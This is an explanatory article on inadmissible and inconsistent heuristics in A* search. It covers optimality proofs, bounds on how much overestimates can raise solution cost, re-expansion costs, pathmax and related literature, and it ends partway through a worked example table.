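# Inadmissible heuristics: how a misleading estimate makes search return worse solutions

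## Search problems, heuristics and value functions

Heuristic search methods in artificial intelligence find a low-cost sequence of steps from a starting situation to a goal. They use an estimate of the remaining cost, called a heuristic, to decide which situation to examine next. Many problems have far too many possible situations to solve without such an estimate. Rubik's Cube, for example, has about 4.3 × 10^19. A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, and inadmissible if it exceeds it for at least one situation. A* (pronounced "A star"), the standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost paths, is certain to return a lowest-cost solution when its heuristic is admissible, but may return a worse one when it is inadmissible. Practitioners often accept that risk for speed. According to *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026),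 systems that combine deep learning with search to solve hard puzzles give up the certainty of a shortest path in practice.

### Search problems

A search problem consists of a set of states, edges that lead from one state to another, a positive cost for each edge, a start state and one or more goal states. A solution is any path from the start to a goal, and its cost is the sum of its edge costs. C* is the lowest cost of any solution. The program usually builds only as much of the graph as it needs, using a rule that produces the neighbours of any given state. If the graph is infinite, the edge costs must also stay above some fixed positive minimum, since otherwise an infinite path could have a finite total cost.

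Road travel is the usual example. Many textbooks use a map of Romania in which the states are towns, the edges are roads and the costs are distances in kilometres, and the task is to drive from Arad to Bucharest. The shortest route, through Sibiu, Rimnicu Vilcea and Pitesti, is 418 km long, so C* = 418. A route through Sibiu and Fagaras passes through fewer towns but is 450 km long.

The heuristic h(n) estimates the lowest cost of reaching a goal from state n, and h*(n) is the true value. For road travel, the straight-line distance to the destination is a natural choice because it can be computed quickly from coordinates. From Arad, this distance is 366 km, while h* is 418 km.

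### Best-first search

Nearly all the algorithms that matter here are versions of best-first search. It keeps an open list of states that it has generated but not yet expanded, and it records the lowest-cost path found so far to each state n. The cost of that path is g(n). Each state on the open list also has a score, f(n).

1. Put the start state on the open list, with g = 0.
2. Take the state with the lowest f off the open list.
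3. If it is a goal, stop and return the recorded path to it.
4. Otherwise expand it, which means generating its successors. For each successor, add the cost of the edge to g. If this is the first path to the successor, or a cheaper one than the path on record, store the new path and put the successor on the open list.
5. Go back to step 2. If the open list is empty, there is no solution.

Step 4 can put a state back on the open list after the search has expanded it. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, gives the procedure both with and without this reopening, and the choice matters for some heuristics.

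What distinguishes one best-first algorithm from another is the score. Uniform-cost search sets f = g and ignores the goal until it gets there. Greedy best-first search sets f = h and ignores the cost already paid. A* sets f = g + h, an estimate of the full cost of a solution that passes through n. (Weighted A*, which multiplies h by a constant, has a section to itself below.)

On the Romanian map, A* first expands Arad, which puts Sibiu on the open list with f = 140 + 253 = 393, Timisoara with 447 and Zerind with 449. It then expands Sibiu, which adds Rimnicu Vilcea at 413 and Fagaras at 415. Expanding Rimnicu Vilcea adds Pitesti at 417. A* expands Fagaras next and finds a 450 km route to Bucharest, but it continues because Pitesti has a lower score. Expanding Pitesti yields a 418 km route, which replaces the 450 km one. Bucharest now has the lowest score on the open list, so the search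 returns the 418 km route. A* tests whether a state is the goal only when it removes that state from the open list. A program that stopped as soon as it generated Bucharest would have returned the longer route, even with an admissible heuristic.

Running all three algorithms on the same map gives the following.

| Algorithm | Score f | Towns expanded before Bucharest | Route returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
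| Uniform-cost search | g | 12 | 418 km |
| A* | g + h | 5 | 418 km |
| Greedy best-first search | h | 3 | 450 km |

One small map isn't enough to support general conclusions about speed, but the pattern is common. The heuristic reduces the work of the search, and relying on it alone reduces the work further but gives somewhat worse solutions.

### Admissible and consistent heuristics

In symbols, h is admissible if h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every state n. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road between two towns is shorter than the straight line. The heuristic h = 0 is also admissible, and it turns A* into uniform-cost search.

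A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the true remaining cost, even if its estimates are inaccurate. The textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions* gives an example in which one location has an estimate of 6, which makes it seem close to the goal, although no path leads from it to the goal. Its true remaining cost is infinite, so the estimate is admissible despite being badly misleading. Conversely, a heuristic could be within 1% of the true cost at every state and still be inadmissible because it sometimes overestimates.

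Consistency is a stricter condition. A heuristic is consistent if it is zero at every goal and never falls by more than the cost of the step along any edge, so that h(n) ≤ c(n, m) + h(m) for each edge from n to m with cost c(n, m). Every consistent heuristic is admissible. To see this, take a cheapest path from n to a goal, n = n₀, n₁, …, n_k, and apply the condition at each edge in turn:

h(n) ≤ c(n₀, n₁) + h(n₁) ≤ c(n₀, n₁) + c(n₁, n₂) + h(n₂) ≤ …
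≤ (sum of all the edge costs) + h(n_k) = h*(n) + 0.

If no path leads from n to a goal, h*(n) is infinite, so h(n) cannot exceed it. An admissible heuristic can still be inconsistent. Suppose a state has an estimate of 8, and an edge of cost 6 leads from it to a state with an estimate of 1. If the true remaining costs are 10 and 4, both estimates are admissible. But the estimate drops by 7 across an edge that costs 6, so the heuristic is inconsistent.

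### Heuristics from easier problems

The standard way to get an estimate that never exceeds h*, without knowing h*, is to relax the problem by dropping some of its rules and then solve the easier problem exactly. *Mechanical Generation of Admissible Heuristics*, by Holte, Schaeffer and Felner, describes relaxation as adding edges to the graph. Every original path remains at the same cost, and the new edges may create shortcuts. The lowest-cost path in the relaxed problem therefore costs no more than the lowest-cost path in the original, so its cost is an admissible heuristic. The heuristic is also consistent. Any original edge from n to m is also in the relaxed problem, so the relaxed distance from n cannot exceed the cost of that edge plus the relaxed distance from m.

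Straight-line distance fits this pattern because it is exactly how far a driver would have to travel if they could leave the roads. Another example comes from the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid with one empty square. If a tile could move to any adjacent square, occupied or not, each tile would travel independently, and the number of moves needed would be the sum of the tiles' horizontal and vertical distances from their places. This sum is called the Manhattan distance, and players can never solve the real puzzle in fewer moves.

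The relaxed problem has to be quick to solve, or computing the heuristic takes more time than it saves. Holte and colleagues recount how Culberson and Schaeffer addressed this in 1994 with pattern databases. They simplified the 15-puzzle by making some of the tiles indistinguishable, calculated every distance to the goal in the simplified puzzle beforehand and stored the results in a lookup table. Two such tables took up nearly a gigabyte, a lot of memory at the time, and reduced the number of expansions by two orders of magnitude compared with the best existing methods. In 1997 Korf used the same idea to find optimal solutions to instances of Rubik's Cube, which standard heuristic search had not managed before.

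In automated planning, an action makes some facts true and others false. A widely used family of heuristics ignores the facts that become false, so a traveller who goes from one town to another is then in both. Geffner points out in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* that finding the lowest-cost plan for this relaxed problem is, in complexity terms, no easier than solving the original problem, whereas finding some plan is quick. Planners therefore use the cost of whatever relaxed plan they find. The lowest-cost relaxed plan would never cost more than h*, the true optimal cost, but the plan they find may, so the heuristic is informative but inadmissible. Many inadmissible heuristics arise this way, when a quick approximation that errs upwards replaces a lower bound that takes too long to compute.

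### Rewards, policies and value functions

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, deals with a problem closely related to search. In each state, the agent chooses an action. The action brings a reward, a number that may be positive or negative, and leads to a next state, possibly at random. Because the agent cannot be sure where an action will lead, it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

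Most work in the field also discounts the future. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on, and V*(s) is the greatest value that any policy can obtain. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

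where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. Given V*, the best action is simply whichever one achieves the maximum. With an estimate V in place of V*, the agent can act in the same way, and the estimate then does the work of a heuristic.

A search problem is a special case of a reinforcement learning problem if the cost of each edge is treated as a negative reward. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) do this in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* for planning problems in which every action costs 1. The agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting, the highest total reward obtainable from a state n is the negative of the lowest remaining cost, so V*(n) = −h*(n), and a heuristic h gives the value estimate V(n) = −h(n).

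Negating costs to get values reverses every inequality. Sibiu is 278 km from Bucharest. An estimate of 300 km is too high as a cost, but as a value it becomes −300, which is lower than the true −278. An overestimate in one literature is therefore an underestimate in the other.

| | In terms of cost | In terms of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admissible | never too high | never too low (optimistic) |
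| Inadmissible | too high for at least one state | too low for at least one state |

A value estimate that is never too high is pessimistic, and it is inadmissible wherever it is below the true value. Reinforcement learning researchers worry about overestimation, where states look better than they are. In search terms, this means distances look too short.

In any maximisation problem the condition is reversed, and an admissible heuristic is one that never underestimates, as the thesis *Deployment Optimization of IoT Devices through Attack Graph Analysis* (2019) puts it. Stern, Kiesel and colleagues, in *Max Is More than Min*, observe that most work on heuristic search looks for low cost, and they study maximisation instead, with examples such as finding the longest path that visits no state twice. The symbol V can stand for either cost or reward, even within one paper. Bonet and Hansen, in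 *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, use it for expected cost through most of their survey, so that a low V is good, but switch to rewards for discounted problems. Their crudest admissible estimate for those problems is the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ. If no step can earn more than 1 and γ is 0.99, no state can be worth more than 100. This bound is the counterpart of h = 0 in cost minimisation.

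Discounting adds a complication that is easy to miss. With a reward of −1 per step, Gehring and colleagues show that

V*(s) = −(1 − γ^{h*(s)}) / (1 − γ),

which is not −h*(s). For a state 100 steps from the goal and γ = 0.99, the true value is about −63.4. Now take an admissible heuristic that puts the distance at 80. Changing its sign gives −80, which is below −63.4, so an optimistic estimate of distance has become a pessimistic estimate of value. The remedy is to discount the heuristic as well. Putting 80 into the formula gives about −55.2, which is above the true value, and the estimate is optimistic again.

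### Three roles for one number

A number attached to a state or a path can be used to define what counts as a good solution, guide the search towards one, or certify how good the answer is. In a search problem, the edge costs and the set of goals define a good solution. The heuristic h doesn't change that definition, so the shortest road from Arad to Bucharest is 418 km long whatever h is. In reinforcement learning, the reward defines a good solution, so a designer who adds a heuristic to the reward can cause a different kind of problem by changing what counts as good.

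Heuristic values can guide search as long as they put the open list in a useful order. Doubling every estimate doesn't change how greedy best-first search behaves, because the order stays the same. It generally does change how A* behaves, because A* adds the estimate h to the path cost so far, g, and the size of h determines how much g affects the order.

A heuristic must be admissible to certify how close a solution is to optimal. Since the straight-line distance from Arad is 366 km, we know before any search that no route can be shorter. A driver who has found the 450 km route therefore knows that it is at most 450/366, or about 1.23, times as long as the best one. Multiplying the heuristic by 1.5 raises the figure for Arad to 549 km. This figure may still help order the open list, but it is not a valid lower bound, since a route of 418 km exists.

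In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) modify A* to output, along with its plan, a proof that no lower-cost plan exists. An independent program can check the proof, which consists of inequalities over 0-1 variables and describes a set of state-cost pairs. The proof shows that the set contains the start state at cost 0, that no action leads out of the set, and that the set contains no goal state at a cost below the plan's. Every reachable pair is therefore in the set, so no lower-cost plan exists. Part of the proof must establish that the heuristic's estimates are lower bounds. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for pattern databases and one other admissible heuristic, with modest overhead.

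## Why overestimating the remaining cost can lose the best path

A* stops when it first removes a goal from the open list, even if other nodes remain there. The solution it returns is sure to be optimal only if none of those nodes could lead to a lower-cost one, which admissibility guarantees. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved this in 1968, and Holte and Zilles (2019) follow their proof closely in a more general setting in "On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A*".

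### The proof

Let P be a lowest-cost path from the start to a goal, and let g*(n) be the lowest cost of any path from the start to n. The cost g(n) that the search records for n can be higher than g*(n) but never lower.

The proof uses one fact about A* that holds whatever the heuristic. Until A* stops, at least one state on P is on the open list with its correct g. At first this is the start state, with g = 0. Later, consider the states on P that A* has expanded while their g was correct, and let m be the last of them along P. It can't be the goal, or A* would have stopped. Let n be the state after m on P. When A* expanded m, it found a path to n of cost g*(m) + c(m, n). This equals g*(n), because any initial part of a lowest-cost path is also a lowest-cost path, so n now has its correct g. A* put n on the open list when its g reached that value and has not expanded it since, or m would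 not be the last such state. So n is still on the open list. The argument relies on reopening, because A* may have expanded n earlier with a higher g. Without reopening, the loss can be larger.

For this state n,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

= g*(n) + h(n), because n has its correct g

≤ g*(n) + h*(n), **because h is admissible**

= C*, because n lies on a cheapest path.

Suppose A* takes a goal t off the open list. The estimate at a goal is zero, so f(t) is the cost of the solution A* is about to return. A* always takes the state with the lowest score, so f(t) ≤ f(n) ≤ C*. No solution costs less than C*, so this one costs exactly C*.

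Only the line in bold uses admissibility. Without admissibility, f(n) can exceed C*, and A* can take a goal reached by a higher-cost path off the list before n. A* may then return a worse solution, but it will still find one if one exists. Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, list this guarantee among the basic properties of A*, and it holds for any finite, nonnegative estimates, even on infinite graphs. Every edge cost is at least some fixed positive minimum, so scores grow without limit along an infinite path, while some open state on a solution path always has a score below a fixed level. A* therefore cannot follow an infinite path forever.

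### Five heuristics on one graph

An example graph has four states: the start S, the goal G, and two states between them, A and B. The edge from S to A costs 1 and the edge from A to G costs 3. The edge from S to B costs 2 and the edge from B to G costs 3. The two solutions cost 4 through A and 5 through B, so C* = 4. The true remaining cost is 3 from both A and B. The estimate at S doesn't matter, because A* always expands S first. We assume that A* breaks ties in favour of the goal.

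With h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 2, both estimates are admissible. After expanding S, A* puts A on the open list with a score of 3 and B with a score of 4. It then expands A, finds G at a cost of 4, and returns that path.

If h(A) is instead 5, which is 2 too high, A scores 6 and B still scores 4, so A* expands B and finds G at a cost of 5. Since 5 is less than 6, it takes G off the list and stops. The value of g(A) was correct, and expanding A next would have revealed the solution of cost 4. A* stopped before doing so because it wrongly treats A's score of 6 as a lower bound on the cost of every solution through A.

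Three other sets of wrong estimates do no damage on the same graph.

| h(A) | h(B) | f(A) | f(B) | Expanded, in order | Cost returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | S, A | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | S, B | 5 |
| 3.9 | 2 | 4.9 | 4 | S, B, A | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 102 | S, A | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | S, A | 4 |

With h(A) = 3.9, A* expands B first and puts G on the open list with a score of 5. But A scores 4.9, so A* expands A before it can stop, and the cost recorded for G drops to 4. The overestimate adds only one expansion. Setting h(B) = 100 is a huge overestimate, but no cheapest path visits B, so the error just keeps A* from expanding B.

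The last row has the same h(A) = 5 that lost the best path in the second row, but here h(B) is also 2 too high, so A stays ahead of B. A uniform error can still lose the best path, because the estimate at the goal stays at zero and any goal already on the open list gains an advantage over the other states. If the graph also had a direct edge from S to G of cost 5, G would join the list at once with a score of 5, ahead of A at 6, and A* would return the higher-cost solution.

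### How much an overestimate can cost

The proof also gives a limit on the damage. Drop the line that needs admissibility and keep the rest. For the open state n on the cheapest path,

f(n) = g*(n) + h(n) = C* + (h(n) − h*(n)).

A* returns a solution that costs no more than f(n), so its cost is at most C* plus the overestimate at n. Dechter and Pearl credit this additive bound to Harris's *The heuristic search under conditions of error* (1974). They state it using the greatest error over all states. They print the error as h* − h, which must be a slip, since the bound needs h − h* to be small. In *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014) derive a version for the open state n alone, with an extra term for any error in g.

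With h(A) = 5, the bound allows a cost of 6, and A* returned a path with a cost of 5. If the edge from B to G cost 4 instead of 3, G and A would tie at 6, A* would take G, and its path would reach the bound, costing 2 more than the best path.

The argument works for any cheapest path, so A* can return a solution that costs k more than C* only if the heuristic overestimates by at least k somewhere on *every* cheapest path. If the estimates along one cheapest path are not too high, overestimates elsewhere do not make the solution worse. A problem with many cheapest paths is therefore less sensitive to overestimates than a problem with only one, since only one of those paths needs to be free of them.

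Small overestimates are also harmless, even on the only cheapest path. If every overestimate along that path is smaller than the gap between C* and the cost of the next-best solution, the bound rules out every solution that costs more than C*. In the four-state graph the gap is 1, so an error of 0.9 at A did no harm. For the drive from Arad to Bucharest, the gap is 32 km. Adding 30 km to the straight-line estimate at every town except Bucharest would make the heuristic inadmissible, but A* would still return the 418 km route. If every edge cost is a whole number, the gap is at least 1, so any overestimate below 1 is safe.

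Dechter and Pearl prove a sharper bound that takes every solution path into account. Each solution path has a highest score f, and M is the lowest of these maxima. A* never returns a solution that costs more than M. The reasoning is the same as before. Until A* stops, each solution path has some state on the open list whose g is no higher than the cost of reaching it along that path. In the four-state graph with h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 2, the highest score, excluding the start, is 6 on the path through A and 5 on the path through B. So M is 5, which is the cost of the solution A* returned.

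They use M to show that an inadmissible heuristic can be almost harmless. Their example is a binary tree of height N in which each branch costs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For p above one half and large N, the cheapest path from the root to a leaf costs close to aN, where a is a constant that depends on p. A natural estimate of the remaining cost is therefore a times the number of levels left. This estimate is too high wherever the branches below a state are cheap, and in the worst case M could be as high as N. But the probability that M exceeds C* by any fixed percentage tends to zero as the tree grows, so on a large enough tree, A* with this heuristic almost always returns a solution within 1% of the cheapest.

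### Estimates that are right along one path

Admissibility is thus sufficient but not necessary for finding an optimal solution. Karpas and Domshlak formalize this old observation in *Optimal Search with Inadmissible Heuristics* (2012). They call a heuristic globally admissible if every solvable problem has at least one optimal solution path along which h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every state. Off that path, the estimates can be arbitrarily high, even infinite. The proof above still holds with P as that path.

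Planners already relied on this property without naming it. If two trucks are interchangeable, a planner can save work by ignoring some of the states that differ only in which truck does what. Ignoring a state has the same effect as giving it an infinite estimate, which is an overestimate for the many ignored states that can still reach the goal. The pruning is safe because it keeps at least one cheapest plan.

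Karpas and Domshlak go further and construct such a heuristic from what the search has found so far. Suppose two trucks and a package are at one depot, the package has to reach another depot, and the plan so far loads it onto the first truck. The planner could still unload it and use the second truck, but no cheapest plan would do so, because loading the first truck would have been pointless. In general, every action in a cheapest plan must have some later use. If a cheaper sequence of actions achieves everything the current one does except for a few facts, a cheapest plan that begins with the current sequence must later use at least one of those facts. The heuristic adds up the cost of meeting such requirements. It can exceed h* because a plan that isn't cheapest need not meet them.

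The estimate now depends on the path by which the search reached the state. If A* first reaches a state on the only optimal plan by a suboptimal path, the estimate there may be infinite, and A* would discard that plan. Karpas and Domshlak therefore make A* recompute the estimate whenever it finds a lower-cost path to a state, which restores the guarantee.

Karpas and Domshlak tested the idea on 1,116 problems from the planning competitions of 1998 to 2008, with half an hour and 6 GB of memory for each. The baseline, an admissible heuristic based on facts that every plan must make true at some point, solved 531 problems. Adding the new requirements raised this to 547. On the problems that every configuration solved, the number of expansions fell from 16.3 million to 12.9 million. A variant that protects only one cheapest plan and may discard all the others solved only 514. It solved none of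 the problems in two domains where the baseline had solved 7 and 15. They attribute this to the discarded plans, since the search takes longer to reach a solution when only one of the cheapest ones is left. A heuristic can overestimate away from one cheapest path, but using that freedom fully made the search slower.

Estimates that change during the search raise a further difficulty, because the classic proofs treat h as a fixed function. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that optimality claims for several planners with changing heuristics rely on ordinary admissibility, without considering how the search and the heuristic affect each other. The paper gives conditions under which an A*-based search still guarantees an optimal solution.

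### Why admissibility is hard to check

A* can return the cheapest path even when the heuristic isn't admissible at every state. In the four-state graph, the heuristics with h(A) = 3.9 and with h(A) = h(B) = 5 both overestimate on the only cheapest path, and A* still returns it. People ask for full admissibility mostly because it is the condition they can establish before solving the problem.

Whether h(n) ≤ h*(n) holds depends on h*, and anyone who knew h* would not need to search. One path from some state to a goal that costs less than the estimate is enough to refute admissibility, but proving it takes an argument that covers every state. Comparing h with h* on small instances or a sample of states can reveal an overestimate but can't rule out others elsewhere. If a graph is small enough to list, a program can check consistency edge by edge without knowing h*, and consistency implies admissibility.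 Rubik's Cube has too many states for this. In practice, people usually know a heuristic is admissible because of how they built it, for instance from a relaxed problem.

The weaker conditions are harder to verify. Knowing that the estimates are sound along one cheapest path ordinarily requires knowing where such a path runs. Karpas and Domshlak's method depends on whether a particular set of facts is exactly what some cheapest continuation would use, and they prove that deciding this is at least as hard as planning itself. They therefore rule out only those sets that a cheaper sequence of actions can also supply, so they never rule out a correct one. The additive bound has the same problem because it requires an upper limit on h − h*, and the gap between the best and next-best solutions is generally unknown until someone has found both.

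### When A* expands the fewest states

The guarantee would be less attractive if another algorithm could provide it with less work. Dechter and Pearl compare A* with every algorithm that has access to the same estimates and returns an optimal solution whenever the estimates are admissible. They count the distinct states each algorithm expands.

If every state on a path from the start to n, including n, has a score below C*, then A* must expand n, because no goal can come off the open list while a state with a lower score is waiting. Dechter and Pearl prove that if the heuristic is consistent, every rival must expand all these states as well. Suppose a rival skips n. Adding an edge from n straight to a goal, at a cost of h(n), keeps the heuristic consistent and creates a solution through n that costs less than C*. But the rival never expands n, so it cannot find the new edge and returns the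 old solution of cost C*, breaking its guarantee of optimality. Holte and Zilles add that the argument covers only deterministic algorithms that learn about the graph by expanding states.

With consistent estimates, A* expands as few states as any rival algorithm, apart from ties. Among states that score exactly C*, it may expand a few that a rival happens to avoid. Dechter and Pearl note that nearly all the admissible heuristics people devise are consistent, because they come from relaxed problems. Even so, A* spends much of its time telling apart candidates of nearly equal merit, and Karpas and Domshlak cite results showing that it may have to examine exponentially many states even when an admissible heuristic is almost perfect.

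The claim fails when the heuristic is admissible but inconsistent. Holte and Zilles show this with a small graph. One edge, of cost 10, leads from the start to the goal. Another, of cost 3, leads to a state X, but a path through a state Y reaches X at a cost of 2. The high estimate at Y gives it a score of 21, while the estimate at X is so low that X scores less than 10. A* therefore expands X before it returns the solution of cost 10. In larger graphs of this kind, which Dechter and Pearl had described earlier, A* may also have to explore an arbitrarily large region beyond X.

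An algorithm that expanded Y first would not need to expand X. Because the estimates are admissible, no solution through Y costs less than 21. The cheapest way to X runs through Y, so no solution through X can cost less than 21 either. But this algorithm has to expand Y, which A* never does. Dechter and Pearl prove that if the heuristic underestimates at every state before the goal on some cheapest path, any competing algorithm that skips a state that A* must expand has to expand at least one that A* avoids. They also prove that no algorithm can expand the fewest states on every problem with admissible estimates.

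They tried to defend the stronger claim by comparing A* only with algorithms that return a cheapest solution whenever A* does, even when some estimates are too high. They argued that these algorithms must expand every state that A* cannot avoid, whether or not the heuristic is consistent. Holte and Zilles disproved this 34 years later by constructing an algorithm that meets the condition and solves the small graph without expanding X.

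The original proof failed because of an overestimate. It adds an edge to the goal, as before, and assumes that A* will find the cheapest solution in the altered graph. If a zero-cost edge is added from X to the goal, the cheapest solution runs through Y and costs 2. But Y still has a score of 21, which is now far too high, so A* goes directly to X and returns a solution of cost 3. Since A* itself misses the cheapest solution, the rival need not find it either, and it returns the one of cost 10. Holte and Zilles prove a replacement that fixes this error with a stricter condition on the rivals. An algorithm whose solutions never cost more than those of A*, on any problem and with any estimates, must expand every state that A* cannot avoid.

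## Inconsistent estimates and states reached first by a worse route

Any inadmissible heuristic that is zero at the goals is also inconsistent, because a consistent heuristic that is zero at the goals never overestimates. Inconsistency adds a second source of error, since A* may expand a state before finding the best route to it. The additive bound above assumes that A* expands the state again when it finds a better route. Expanding states again takes time, and many programs skip it and keep the worse route.

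### How A* expands a state too early

With a consistent heuristic this can't happen. Suppose A* is about to expand n with a g above g*(n), the true cheapest cost of reaching it. Some state m on the cheapest route to n is then still on the open list with its correct g, and consistency gives

f(m) = g*(m) + h(m) ≤ g*(m) + (cost from m to n) + h(n) = g*(n) + h(n) < f(n).

So A* would have taken m first.

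*Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* (Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, 2011) gives a small graph where this fails even though no estimate is too high. The edge from the start to B costs 1, and the edge from the start to C costs 3. The edge from B to C costs 1, and the edge from C to the goal costs 5. The cheapest solution goes through B and then C, and costs 7. The estimates are 6 at B, which is exact, and 1 at C, which is 4 too low. C therefore scores 4 and B scores 7. A* expands C first and puts the goal on the open list at 8. It then expands B and finds that C can be reached at cost 2. If A* expands C again, it finds the solution of cost 7. If it does not, it stops with a recorded cost of 8.

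Inconsistent heuristics are easy to make by accident. To save memory, programmers often compress a pattern database by merging entries and keeping the lowest value in each group. The heuristic stays admissible, but the estimates of two neighbouring states may fall by different amounts, which can make it inconsistent. Estimates that change during the search can have the same effect. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* gives an example in which A* reopens states because their estimates rise while they are on the open list.

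Inconsistency doesn't always lead to re-expansion, though. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* lowers a neural network's estimates by a constant to remove overestimates. This doesn't change the differences between neighbouring states' estimates, so it doesn't improve consistency. Yet A* reopened an average of 0.00 states on the small puzzles tested.

### Expanding again

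Martelli showed in 1977 how slow re-expansion can be. His graphs have admissible heuristics, and each extra state roughly doubles the work. Felner and colleagues trace A* on one of these graphs, with five states and a goal. The cheapest path visits n₅, n₄, n₃, n₂ and n₁ in that order, but the estimate at n₄ is so high that A* first explores all the routes that avoid it. A* expands n₅ and n₄ once each, n₃ twice, n₂ four times and n₁ eight times, for a total of 16 expansions. Each time it returns to n₁, it has found a route cheaper by only 1. At that rate, a graph with 30 states besides the goal would take 2²⁹ expansions, or about 537 million.

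Zhang, Sturtevant and colleagues write in *A\* Search with Inconsistent Heuristics* that people largely stopped using inconsistent heuristics because of this result. Felner and colleagues think that was an overreaction, because the number of expansions grows exponentially only when the numbers in the graph do too. Suppose every edge cost is a whole number. Each re-expansion of a state then lowers its g by at least 1, so r re-expansions lower it by at least r. The cheaper route must contain a state whose estimate is at least r, or A* would have followed that route sooner. A* expands that state before it reaches the goal, so with an admissible heuristic C* is at least r. Hence A* expands no state more than C* + 1 times. For a puzzle with a 50-move solution and moves of cost 1, that means at most 51 expansions per state, which is still a lot but not exponential.

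Martelli also proposed an algorithm called B to fix the problem. B stores F, the highest score of any state it has expanded. Whenever some open states score below F, it expands the one with the lowest g, ignoring the estimates. F can rise only when B expands a state for the first time, and B never expands a state twice while F stays the same. B therefore needs at most about N² expansions for N states, and it still returns an optimal solution.

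Mérő's pathmax, from 1984, changes the estimates instead. When A* expands a state p and generates a successor s, it sets

h(s) ← max( h(s), h(p) − c(p, s) ).

If getting from p to the goal costs at least h(p), then getting there from s must cost at least h(p) minus the cost of the edge from p to s. With pathmax, the score never falls along the path A* has just followed. A* can still re-expand nodes, though people sometimes assume it can't. In the graph with B and C, A* generates C from the start and expands it before expanding B, so B's high estimate comes too late to delay C's expansion. Pathmax also relies on admissibility. If h(p) is an overestimate, pathmax can pass the error on to p's successors.

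When every edge can be travelled in both directions at the same cost, Felner and colleagues also pass estimates back from a successor to its parent, and from there to the other successors. They call this bidirectional pathmax. Suppose a parent has an estimate of 2, its two successors have estimates of 5 and 1, and each edge costs 1. The parent's estimate rises to 5 − 1 = 4, and the other successor's estimate then rises from 1 to 4 − 1 = 3.

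They tested bidirectional pathmax on 75 maps from commercial games, scaled to 512 × 512 grids. The baseline heuristic was octile distance, the length of the shortest route on a grid with no obstacles and diagonal moves allowed. They also built ten better heuristics from stored distances to ten fixed locations, and picked one at random for each state. These estimates were never lower than octile distance, but the random choice made them inconsistent, and A* made almost ten times as many expansions as with octile distance. With bidirectional pathmax, it made fewer than with octile distance and came close to a search that took the maximum of all ten heuristics at every state. Passing values only one step worked best, and passing them further can take on the order of N² steps without saving any expansions.

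A later method, from *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019), avoids most of the quadratic growth in expansions. It runs a series of searches, each with a ceiling on f and a budget of expansions. Each search expands states in order of g, so it never expands a state twice. The method adjusts the ceiling by repeated doubling and halving, and doubles the budget when it is too small. With whole-number costs, the total number of expansions is at most proportional to N log C*, where N is the number of states reachable without exceeding a score of C*. On a graph of Mérő's with about 20,000 states, A* and B both made 75 million expansions, while versions of the new method made between 36,000 and 752,000.

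### Keeping the worse route

A program that never re-expands makes at most N expansions, but it can return a worse solution. Valenzano and colleagues worked out how much worse. They measure the inconsistency of an edge from n to m by how far the drop in the estimate exceeds the cost of the edge:

INC(n, m) = max( h(n) − h(m) − c(n, m), 0 ).

Let n₀, n₁, …, n_k be a cheapest path from the start to a goal. They prove that a search without re-expansion returns a solution of cost at most

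C* + INC(n₁, n₂) + INC(n₂, n₃) + … + INC(n_{k−1}, n_k).

The heuristic need not be admissible, but it must be nonnegative, zero at goals, and finite wherever a goal is reachable.

The proof uses the first state n_i on this path that is still open when the search stops. As in the additive bound, the solution costs at most C* plus the overestimate at n_i, but here the bound also includes any error in g(n_i), which has a separate limit from the overestimate.

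The overestimate at n_i is at most the total inconsistency along the path from n_i to the goal. Along this path, the estimate falls from h(n_i) to zero, and the edge costs add up to h*(n_i). If h(n_i) is greater than h*(n_i), the estimate must fall by more than the edge cost on some edges, and these excesses must add up to at least h(n_i) − h*(n_i).

The error in g is at most the inconsistency from n₁ to n_i. When the search expands a state on the path, the next state inherits at most that state's error. New error can enter only when the search jumps ahead and expands a state q on the path while an earlier state p is still open. It does that only if f(q) ≤ f(p), which rearranges to

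error in g(q) ≤ error in g(p) + [ h(p) − h(q) − (cost from p to q) ].

The bracketed term is at most the inconsistency between p and q, so the limit carries over from p to q. One error therefore depends only on the edges before n_i, and the other only on the edges after it. The first edge of the path doesn't count, because the search always expands the start first and so has the correct g for n₁.

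Their example has a cheapest path of cost 19.

| State | h | h* | Cost of next edge | Inconsistency of that edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n₀ | 18 | 19 | 2 | 2 (not counted) |
| n₁ | 14 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| n₂ | 11 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| n₃ | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| n₄ | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| n₅ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n₆ (goal) | 0 | 0 | | |

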